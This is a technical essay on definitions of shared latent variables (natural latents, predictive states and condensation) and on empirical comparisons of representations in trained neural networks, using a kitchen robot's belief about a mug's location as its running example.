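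If each sensor takes nine readings while the mug stays put, we can treat each set of nine as one observable. A majority vote is wrong only when at least five of the nine readings are wrong, which happens about once in 1,100 sets. The vote leaves about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the mug, and the exact count of readings for each answer leaves about 0.005.

| Bits | One reading each | Nine readings each |
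| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest exactly redundant variable ($K$) | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Smallest exact mediator ($C$) | 0.74 | at most 1.00 |
| Redundancy error of the mug's location | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| Bound for any other exact mediator | 0.94 | 0.009 |

$K$ is still zero because any sequence of nine readings is possible wherever the mug is. But the two sensors' majority votes disagree only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 18% for single readings. This agreement is close enough to a deterministic constraint for the theorem to be useful.

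The improvement depends on the readings being independent and on the mug staying where it is. If a smear on the lens causes a sensor's mistakes, all nine readings may be wrong together, and the error stays at 0.47 bits. If the second sensor takes its readings later, with a 10% chance that somebody has moved the mug in between, the error for the mug's original location also rises back to about 0.47 bits. Good candidates are therefore variables that change slowly and leave many separate traces. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general case in which a randomly changing system is observed at two widely separated times. If its state splits into a part that almost certainly persists and a part that the system forgets, the persistent part should be an approximate natural latent between the two times.

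### How to cut the world into parts

Whether a variable is slow enough depends on how the designer divides the observations. Suppose each sensor takes nine readings in the morning and nine in the afternoon, with a 10% chance that the mug moves at noon. If $X_1$ is everything from the first sensor and $X_2$ everything from the second, both the morning location and the afternoon location are redundant to within about 0.005 bits. If $X_1$ is instead all the morning readings and $X_2$ all the afternoon readings, neither location is redundant to that tolerance. Dividing by sensor favours variables that are visible from several places, even briefly, whereas dividing by time favours variables that last.

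The error bound also grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. Treating every roll as a separate observable gives a poor guarantee, while treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables should give a much better one. A designer should therefore prefer a few large observables, each with plenty of evidence, to many small ones.

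For continuous quantities, more data doesn't remove all of the error. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* starts from an identity that holds for any latent and any two observables:

$$I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) = I(X_1,X_2;\Lambda) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Each term on the left measures how much one observable adds to what the other already reveals about the latent, and neither term can exceed the corresponding redundancy error. If the latent mediates exactly, the last term is zero and the left-hand side is at least $C - I$. For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, that gap is $\log_2(1+\rho)$. It approaches one bit, or half a bit per observable, as the variables become nearly identical, but drops to zero if they are exactly identical.

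The biased die gives some intuition for the half bit. After one long run of rolls, a second run of the same length doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimated bias. The second run therefore provides half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. Accepting some mediation error lowers the other error, but for nearly identical Gaussian observables the larger of the two can't go below about 0.2 bits.

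This is a minor obstacle for belief supervision. Half a bit is small compared with the many bits that two sharp views of a kitchen share, and the designer's target doesn't have to mediate. A designer who can't get both cameras to agree on the mug's coordinates to the millimetre can instead supervise which shelf the mug is on. The cameras will then disagree only when the mug is close to a boundary.

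### A million-bit channel

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables, which two separately trained agents never will. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly identical predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, do not guarantee nearly identical natural latents.

The counterexample is a channel that carries a million bits, where $X_1$ is the input and $X_2$ is the output. If the channel works, the input is a random message and the output is an exact copy, so the message is an exact natural latent. If the channel is broken, the input and output are independent random strings, so there is no dependence to explain and a constant, or "empty", latent is exactly natural.

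Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken:

$$P_A = (1-2^{-50})\,P_{\text{works}} + 2^{-50}\,P_{\text{broken}}$$
$$P_B = 2^{-50}\,P_{\text{works}} + (1-2^{-50})\,P_{\text{broken}}$$

For any input and output, neither learner assigns a probability more than about $2^{50}$ times the other's. The divergence between their predictions is therefore at most about 50 bits in either direction, for a system of up to two million bits.

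Under Bob's distribution, the empty latent is perfectly redundant. Its mediation error is the mutual information between input and output, roughly $2^{-50} \times 10^6$, or about a billionth of a bit. Under Alice's distribution, the input $X_1$ mediates exactly and determines itself. The output fails to determine $X_1$ only if the channel is broken, so the remaining redundancy error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both learners have a nearly exact natural latent, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

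With a channel of $n$ bits and a weight of $2^{-m}$, the errors are about $n2^{-m}$ and the divergence is about $m$. Setting $n = 2^{m/2}$ and increasing $m$ makes both latents arbitrarily precise, but the gap between them grows exponentially in the divergence, so no bound based on divergence alone can hold.

By other measures, however, Alice and Bob hardly agree. She is almost certain that the output will match the input and he is almost certain that it won't, so a single message would show which of them is right. The post acknowledges that a small divergence may not mean two distributions are close, but keeps the measure because so much of information theory depends on it.

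Several readers doubted that the example matters. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists model the whole brain, so a small update should sometimes produce very different latents. Another expected such tipping points to exist and only hoped they would be rare. A third saw no reason to think that agents trained on somewhat different data would differ the way Alice and Bob do.

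Their doubts seem justified for anything both learners have observed often, since one message through the channel provides far more than 50 bits of evidence. The counterexample is more worrying for situations neither learner has observed, such as a kitchen in which a camera has failed. One remedy in the post is to define everything under a single true distribution of the environment. A designer who measures the errors on real recordings comes close to this if the recordings resemble the places where the agent will work.

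### Latents that survive a change of weights

Another reader suggested that a sensible agent would keep the two hypotheses apart, with a latent and a probability for each. That works well here. Let the latent be the message if the output matches the input, and "nothing" otherwise. Given this latent, the input and output are almost exactly independent under any mixture of the two distributions. The input or the output alone determines the latent except for whether the message got through, which leaves at most one bit of uncertainty, and far less than a billionth of a bit at Alice's and Bob's weights. So Alice and Bob can share this latent, though they disagree about how often it will contain a message.

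*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* states the idea as a theorem. Several distributions $P_k$ over the same observables are mixed with weights $\alpha_k$, and a fixed rule defines a latent from the observables. If the latent is natural to within $\epsilon$ for every choice of weights, it is natural to within $\epsilon$ under each $P_k$. This follows by putting all the weight on $P_k$, and the post calls this version trivial.

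It also offers a version with a weaker requirement, in which the latent has to be natural only at the current weights, provided that small changes to the weights leave its errors unchanged to first order. This version works for redundancy, where the error under $P_k$ is at most $\epsilon/\alpha_k$. Dividing by $\alpha_k$ explains what went wrong for Alice, because a billionth of a bit divided by $2^{-50}$ is about a million bits.

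The weaker requirement isn't enough for mediation. Suppose that two bits always match under one distribution and always differ under another. In an equal mixture they are independent, so the empty latent has no mediation error. Zero is the lowest possible error, so the error's gradient is also zero there. Yet under either distribution alone, the empty latent has a mediation error of one bit. A designer should therefore measure a candidate's errors separately in each kind of kitchen, rather than infer them from a mixture.

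One reader of the theorem imagined a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. If "market factors" are a natural latent between two halves of the stocks, and remain so however the firm weights its models, then every model must use them. If one model instead produces random prices, market factors will stop being a natural latent as soon as that model gets more weight.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also proposes a more general repair, which redraws each observable from its distribution given the others and uses the redrawn values as the latent. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* calls this latent competitively optimal, meaning that its errors are within fixed bounds of the best achievable. If its errors are large enough, then, no very good latent exists. Alice's and Bob's redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but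 what a given value of the latent implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. The first post proves a bound of this kind for any two distributions, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and the post calls it "mediocre".

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Many plausible shared variables are natural only in the weaker, stochastic sense, in which neither observable has to determine the latent. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a cold bathroom, where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. After seeing the mirror, someone learns almost nothing more about the temperature by checking for goose pimples, but neither observation reveals the exact temperature. The deterministic counterpart is whether the bathroom is cold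 enough for fog, which works only if fog and goose pimples begin at about the same temperature.

Lorell's machine-checked proof from the previous section shows that a deterministic latent always exists in such cases, with a total error at most a constant times that of the stochastic latent. According to the discussion under *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, contributors have since cut the constant from 1771 to below 7, in a proof checked in Lean. So a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with a total error of less than 0.007 bits. A separate computer-assisted argument, not in Lean, shows that the constant must be greater than 2. Another contributor has proved versions for any number of observables, with bounds that depend on that number.

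However, the theorem bounds only the sum of the errors. The same contributor wanted a version that would keep the mediation error from rising at all and limit the redundancy errors separately. A language model found a counterexample, which another commenter posted and the contributor accepted. It uses a fair bit, a noisy copy of that bit, and a latent that reveals the bit one time in a thousand and is otherwise blank. The latent's mediation error is very slightly lower than a constant's. Any deterministic variable with mediation error as low as the latent's has about a thousand times its redundancy error.

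The result is useful because stochastic latents are easier to look for. Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and then computing the deterministic constraint between them. A designer could use that constraint as a candidate target.

### Beliefs and thin evidence

Redundancy can seem like the wrong requirement for a belief. Designers supervise beliefs because agents often have to act on poor evidence, and an agent seems not to need a belief about something that every camera shows clearly. Designers who followed the theory might then supervise beliefs about the fridge, which is always in plain sight, but not about a mug behind a cupboard door.

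The observables in the theorem, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are whole parts of the world and can include observations the agent hasn't made yet. This objection depends on wrongly equating them with the evidence an agent has at one moment. After one reading from the first sensor, the correct belief about the mug is 90% to 10%. If the second reading contradicts the first, the correct belief goes back to 50–50. The mug's location is redundant to within 0.005 bits throughout, because that figure refers to all nine readings from each sensor.

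The agent's uncertainty is also tied to the later evidence. Suppose that the robot's future observations $F$, under a fixed sequence of actions, determine the location as $f(F)$. If its hidden state $h$ is as good as its full history for predicting those observations, then

$$P\big(f(F) \mid h\big) = P\big(f(F) \mid \text{history}\big)$$

So if a robot predicts well but has only glimpsed the mug, its hidden state determines the correct probabilities for where the mug is. The same later observations could serve as training labels. The earlier caveats about agents trained only on reward still apply.

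The reply also works only if the evidence eventually turns up. If somebody used a mug for raw egg, rinsed it and put it back, the robot may have good reason to care about this but never see anything that settles the question. The robot can also prevent the evidence from arriving, for example by throwing away a mug it believes is cracked.

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee covers only variables that the chosen observables nearly determine. A reader of their paper remarked that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, and this was accepted in the reply. Whether a mug is clean enough is one example. Footage of the whole household might reveal whose standard applies, if one person keeps returning tea-stained mugs to the sink and another keeps drinking from them. The designer would then need observables that include the people as well as the mugs, and enough mornings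 of each person's behaviour for their standard to show in both parts of the record.

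## Two other definitions of a shared variable

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents must be recoverable from each part of the world alone, and noise or partial overlap often makes that impossible. Computational mechanics, a theory from the study of chaotic systems, does not require this. It uses the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does, and such a summary always exists.

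### Histories that imply the same future

Call two histories equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next:

$$h \sim h' \iff P(F \mid h) = P(F \mid h')$$

Here $F$ is the whole sequence of future observations. A group of equivalent histories is a predictive state, also called a causal state.

This grouping is unique. Let $R$ be any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. Two histories with the same value of $R$ get the same prediction, which must be correct for both, so they belong to the same group. Therefore $R$ determines the predictive state. Any optimal predictor has this information, whatever else it stores, and two summaries that store nothing else differ only in how they label the groups. Unlike a predictive state, which need only be a function of the past, a natural latent must also be determined by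 the future alone.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A process called Zero-One-Random emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip, and repeats, so it might produce 010011010. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of one third for each position in the cycle. Suppose the first token is 0. It was either the fixed 0, with probability 1/3, or a coin flip that came up 0, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The odds are two to one that it was the fixed 0, in which case the fixed 1 comes next. Continuing in this way gives seven beliefs:

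| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Flip is next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After three tokens the observer always knows the position and cycles through the last three rows. Every history, however long, falls into one of these seven groups.

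Three of the rows give a 50% chance that the next token is 0, but they are different predictive states because they give different odds for the token after that 0. If the next token after 01 is 0, it is the coin flip, so another 0 must follow. If the next token after 10 is 0, another 0 can't follow. If the first token seen is 0, the chance of another 0 is one third. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next token couldn't tell these states apart and would predict worse one step later.

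In this process the position in the cycle is also an exact natural latent between a long past and a long future, because it can be determined from either one. If every token had a small chance of error, there would no longer be an exact natural latent, as happens with noisy sensors. The predictive states would still exist, but there would be many more of them.

### Belief states inside a transformer

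Shai and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict the next token would represent these beliefs. They first used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The hidden state could be the location of a mug, which is in the sink, the cupboard or a third place, and each token could be a sensor's report of that location. At each step there is a 10% chance that somebody moves the mug, and then the sensor reports the right place 85% of the time. After two reports of the sink, the correct belief is 97% sink. After one report of the sink and then one of the cupboard, it is 36% sink, 59% cupboard and 5% for the third place. The reports never make the location certain, so new beliefs keep appearing, and they form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

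The network was a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It had four layers, a context of ten tokens, and a residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) of 64 numbers. It never saw the hidden states or the correct beliefs. After training, the team fitted a linear map from the final activations $a$ to the correct belief $b$:

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

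The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 input variables can produce an expected pattern by overfitting, so the controls matter. The map still worked when the team fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved along with the network's predictions.

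But in Mess3, the odds for the next token already reflect the distances between beliefs, so the result doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond those odds. The second test used a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next token. No single layer represented the beliefs well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched differences in next-token odds much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). On its own, this fit would give me somewhat less confidence than the first, because joining the layers gives the regression at least 256 inputs and the team reported the shuffling control only for Mess3.

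Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. They cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, and the linear form is a finding about what training produces. It doesn't seem specific to transformers, since they also cite a replication in recurrent networks.

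Later theory gives a reason to expect something similar in language models. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that, under two conditions, the representation a model learns from next-token prediction is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual hidden concepts given the text so far. The possible next tokens must be diverse enough to distinguish the concepts, and the text must leave almost no uncertainty about them. The second condition excludes cases like the mug with the noisy sensor, which belief supervision is meant for. The difference between probabilities and their logarithms also matters for a belief head, because a readout that suits one scale may fit the other badly. For example, 1% and 0.01% are close together as probabilities, but their logarithms are far apart.

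### A unique summary that is hard to label

These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that, for a realistic board game or natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could hold only a compressed version. Computing the correct beliefs to compare with the network's also becomes intractable.

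Ten mugs in a kitchen, each in one of eight places, have $8^{10}$, or about a billion, joint arrangements, and a full belief gives each arrangement a probability. If the mugs move independently, ten separate beliefs carry the same information in 70 free numbers, seven per mug. But the definition of a predictive state doesn't divide the summary by mug. The summary also keeps every detail that helps predict any future observation, including the flicker of the kitchen light.

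The groups also have no names. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same observations, so the observations determine only the probabilities of future observations, not whether the hidden states are "sink" and "cupboard" or something else. A designer could train on those probabilities directly, using the robot's own recordings as labels, but would still have to choose which of the countless questions about the future to ask.

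### Filing information by the questions it answers

Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, starts from a list of questions. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk answers from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. The clerk must fetch every notebook that has any matching tag, and the only goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the equations should go in a notebook tagged for both. Otherwise, the clerk has to fetch the same material twice when a visitor asks about both subjects.

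In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the notebooks are latent variables. The scope $S$ of a latent $Y_S$ is the set of givens it is tagged with. The latents tagged with a given must be enough to reconstruct it. For a query $A$, the score adds up everything the clerk has to read:

$$\chi(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \emptyset} H\big(Y_S \mid \text{all } Y_T \text{ with } T \supsetneq S\big) \;\ge\; H(X_A)$$

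The conditioning is there because a notebook with wider scope is always retrieved along with the narrower ones, so the narrower ones don't need to repeat its contents. A condensation is perfect if the score equals the entropy $H(X_A)$ for every query.

Kirchner gives a small example in *elementary condensation* (2026). A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three tokens is then one of two words on that topic. The topic takes one bit, and each word takes one more. The table compares three ways to organize this information.

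| Query | Entropy in bits | Each token stored whole | Topic filed under all three tokens | Topic filed under tokens 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the scheme that files the topic under everything it affects avoids reading it twice.

### What two good condensations share

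Under Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, if two people perfectly condense the same givens, then for any scope, the latents at that scope and all wider scopes in one condensation determine the corresponding latents in the other. In a perfect condensation, any single given within a latent's scope determines that latent, and latents depend on one another only through those with wider scopes. For imperfect scores, an approximate version of the theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty, but information can leak into neighbouring scopes, so the designer may need a slightly larger set of latents to recover the same concept.

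The first condition resembles redundancy, but it applies scope by scope, which helps when no natural latent exists. Suppose there are two cameras in the kitchen and a third in the hall. All three show whether the lights are on, but only the kitchen cameras show whether the mug is on the shelf. A natural latent over all three views would have to be visible from the hall, so it couldn't include the mug. Without the mug, the kitchen views would still be dependent, so there is no natural latent. A condensation stores the lights under all three cameras, the mug under the two in the kitchen, and each camera's private noise under that camera. Every query then takes exactly as many bits as its entropy.

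Natural latents are a special case. Given a candidate $\Lambda$, file it under all the observables and file each observable under itself. The excess cost of a query is then

$$\chi(A) - H(X_A) = H(\Lambda \mid X_A) + \Big[\sum_{i \in A} H(X_i \mid \Lambda) - H(X_A \mid \Lambda)\Big]$$

The first term is at most the redundancy error, and the bracket is the mediation error for the observables in $A$. A good natural latent therefore gives a good condensation.

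The theorem still guarantees agreement only about the mug and the lights together, because the lights have a wider scope. Another perfect condensation could store the exclusive-or of the mug and the lights in place of the mug, and a linear belief head couldn't recover the mug's state from it, just as with natural latents. If both kitchen cameras also show the kettle, the mug and the kettle have the same scope and share a single latent.

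Adding a given that depends on the mug but not the kettle would separate them, so the choice of original questions matters a lot. In *condensation and relevance*, Demski describes the assumption as agreement on a few variables, such as scientific instrument readings. The agents have to agree that these variables exist but can disagree about their values. This requires less agreement than a full list of concepts would, but a designer who adds "where is the mug?" as a given has already chosen the belief variable.

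### When no perfect condensation exists

Demski notes that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. For example, suppose the three givens are two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or. Any two of the three are independent, so no non-constant latent can be determined by each of them alone. Each bit must therefore be stored separately, and answering a query about all three requires reading three bits, although their joint entropy is only two. Predictive states handle the same data easily if the bits arrive in order, because the first two determine the third.

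A biased coin causes a more ordinary problem. The bias is the obvious latent for a series of flips, but one flip gives little information about it, so a clerk answering a question about one flip has to read far more information than the answer contains. Eisenstat has since proposed a weaker requirement, almost perfect condensation, in which a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough group of the givens in its scope. If the scopes are also well separated, the latents in two such condensations should match one to one. Without that separation, a small set of latents in one condensation should determine each latent in the other. The definition is still changing, and Eisenstat considers the worked examples so far rather artificial.

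Separation is hard to get. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent might describe the tree's position and rough shape, and another might describe a branch. Unless the tree is much larger than the branch, an observer who sees no part of the branch may not know the tree's shape very well, so the two latents are hard to separate. The number of observations can also be a poor guide to how informative they are, since a hundred neighbouring points show less of a shape than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests measuring how well the observations cover the scope instead of counting them.

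His other test case is a random walk. Two people could summarise the same walk by recording its position at a few chosen times, then filling in the stretches between them. If they choose different times, their variables won't match one to one, but a few of one person's variables will nearly determine each of the other's. The variables of two robots that tracked a moving mug might correspond in this looser way. That would be enough to translate between the robots, but it wouldn't give a designer one canonical set of labels.

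Kirchner points out that Eisenstat's paper includes no algorithm for finding a condensation and that the number of possible scopes doubles with each given. He therefore scored features that existing methods extract from networks. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no facts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. When the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared, principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions of greatest variation, did better. On random windows of web text, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits over storing each token whole, which Kirchner attributes to his choice of token positions as the givens. His results support the score as a measuring tool, but they don't test the objectivity theorem on trained models, because he did not check whether two networks with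 good scores find the same concepts.

An algorithmic version of condensation replaces probabilities with the lengths of actual strings, so it could apply to a single recording. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Jeremy Gillen describes a problem with a simple form of it. If 70% of a long string of random bits are ones, a latent for that proportion should help, but it saves nothing because each separately stored bit still takes at least one whole bit. According to Gillen, Eisenstat has an unpublished fix in which the widest latent assigns probabilities to the others, and the score uses those probabilities instead of lengths.

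### Theorems that separate the concepts

Identifiability theorems address the problem of the mug and the kettle more directly, by giving conditions under which the data determine each hidden concept separately. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) assumes that an unknown, smooth and invertible function turns the concepts into the observation, and that the concepts are independent once the class of the observation is known. Wings and feathers, for example, are related across animals in general but independent among birds. If the classes are diverse enough, the concepts can be identified without assuming what kind of concepts they are. If only some comparisons between classes are informative, some of the concepts can still be identified. A designer might sort kitchen recordings into breakfasts, which involve mugs and the kettle, and washing-up, which involves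 only the mugs.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves a related result, that each concept in a layered arrangement can be identified up to a relabelling of its values. One condition is that no two latent variables have exactly the same parents and children. A mug and a kettle that affect only the same two cameras would violate this condition, so the designer would have to merge them or add an observation that only one of them affects.

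These guarantees also depend on the observations revealing the concepts. Zheng et al. assume an invertible function, and *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* requires each layer to be a deterministic function of the layer below. A single image of a closed cupboard meets neither requirement for the mug inside, but a long recording in which somebody opens the door might meet them.

### The three definitions compared

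The kitchen robot's designer can use natural latents to test a proposed variable, such as which shelf the mug is on. Predictive states define how much a good predictor must remember, and condensation sorts that information by the questions it helps to answer. All three start from an agreed probability distribution over the observations or givens.

| | Natural latents | Predictive states | Condensation |
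| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must be agreed beforehand | How to divide the world into observables | The stream of observations and where the past ends | The list of given variables |
| What is guaranteed | Every exact mediator determines the variable | Every optimal summary of the past determines the state | Perfect condensations agree on each scope taken together with all wider ones |
| Does it always exist? | No | Yes, but it may have infinitely many values | Some filing scheme always exists, but a perfect one may not |
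| Can it be computed at scale? | Errors can be estimated for a proposed variable, but finding candidates is harder | Exactly only for small processes | There is no general algorithm, and the number of possible scopes doubles with each given |

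## What comparisons of trained models show

Natural latents, predictive states and condensations describe what different learners could share. Researchers study what trained networks actually share by feeding the same inputs to separately trained models and comparing their internal activations. Most of this work concerns vision and language models. Since 2024, much of it has been a dispute over whether such models become more alike as they improve, and the answer depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

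### Two similarity scores

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. Lists from two networks usually differ in length, and the fifth number in one has no particular connection to the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) compares neighbours. For each of $n$ inputs, one finds the $k$ other inputs closest to it in model A, does the same in model B, and counts how many appear in both sets:

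$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' representations, with one row per input and each column shifted to have mean zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when the two models' tables of pairwise similarities are proportional. If each model has only one number per input, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers.

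Suppose there are six photographs of a mug, two in each of three places, and three models that each represent a photograph by one number:

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sink, first | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sink, second | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Shelf, first | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Shelf, second | 11 | 1 | 13 |
| Dishwasher, first | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Dishwasher, second | 21 | 21 | 21 |

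In both A and B, the nearest neighbour of every photograph is the other photograph of the same place, so their mKNN with $k=1$ is 1. But the middle place is the shelf in A and the sink in B, and their CKA is only 0.25. Model C keeps A's overall order, and its CKA with A is 0.91. However, C's second sink photograph is closer to a shelf photograph than to the other sink photograph, and only two of the six photographs have the same nearest neighbour in C as in A, so the mKNN of A and C is 0.33.

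Neither score is zero for unrelated models. Both scores average 0.2 over all possible shuffles of B's numbers among the photographs. The CKA of 0.25 between A and B is only slightly higher.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) began the dispute by proposing that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, and in this version images and captions are shadows of the same world.

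They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 benchmark tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They computed mKNN with $k=10$ for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer, and kept the highest score for each pair of models. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, even against vision models never trained on text.

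The scores rose only to about 0.16, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

Their theory predicts much more than shared neighbours. They consider learners trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under ideal conditions, the similarity such a learner assigns to observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ is

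$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $P$ describes which observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. Kettles and mugs would be similar because they appear together more often than chance. If every event in the world had exactly one image and exactly one caption, the probabilities would be the same for images and captions, and the two learners would agree on all similarities. Real captions leave out most of what an image contains, and an image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that longer captions raised the scores.

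One of their results does concern a variable that a designer could name, namely colour. Distances between colours in language models resemble the distances people perceive, and the team recovered roughly the same layout from how often colours occur together in images.

The general result is encouraging but vague for the designer of a kitchen robot, because a rise in the average similarity between models on Wikipedia images doesn't identify any variable that the models share. Huh and colleagues also name robotics as a field where they have yet to see the same convergence, partly because it has no standard way of representing the state of the world. The designer started with the same problem, since there was no list of variables for describing the robot's world.

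### Similarity by chance

Larger models are usually wider (more numbers per layer) and deeper (more layers). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that width and depth can each raise similarity scores for models that have nothing in common.

Width affects CKA because, in a space with enough dimensions, the vectors for unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles. Each model's table of similarities has large values where an input is compared with itself and values near zero elsewhere, so two such tables match well whatever the models have learned. For independent random representations with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as $d/n$. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues reran, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. The chance level of mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width.

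Depth matters because researchers keep the highest score over all pairs of layers. A 12-layer vision model and a 30-layer language model have 360 such pairs, and the highest of 360 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 50.

Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. One shuffles which caption goes with which image, applies the same shuffle to every layer, and finds the highest score over all pairs of layers again. Many repetitions give a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated models would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

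$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

An observed CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for instance, becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. It also fell for other measures that use the whole arrangement of inputs, but for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. The team therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

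A designer who compares two robots' networks should run this kind of shuffle, which requires no retraining. But the method's guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable, and consecutive frames from a robot's camera are nearly identical. The shuffle would have to keep these near-copies together, or the estimated chance level could be wrong.

### Larger collections of images

A collection of 1,024 Wikipedia images may contain only a few vehicles besides a given car, so a vision model and a language model will both place those vehicles among the car's nearest neighbours. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

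Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement holds in larger collections. They kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries and enlarged the collection in which the models look for neighbours. With $k=10$, the mKNN between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding images doesn't automatically cause such a fall.

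Agreement between vision and language models did stay stable when $k$ was kept at 1% of the collection's size as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories. They point out that ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs is also about 1%, so the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local are fairly coarse.

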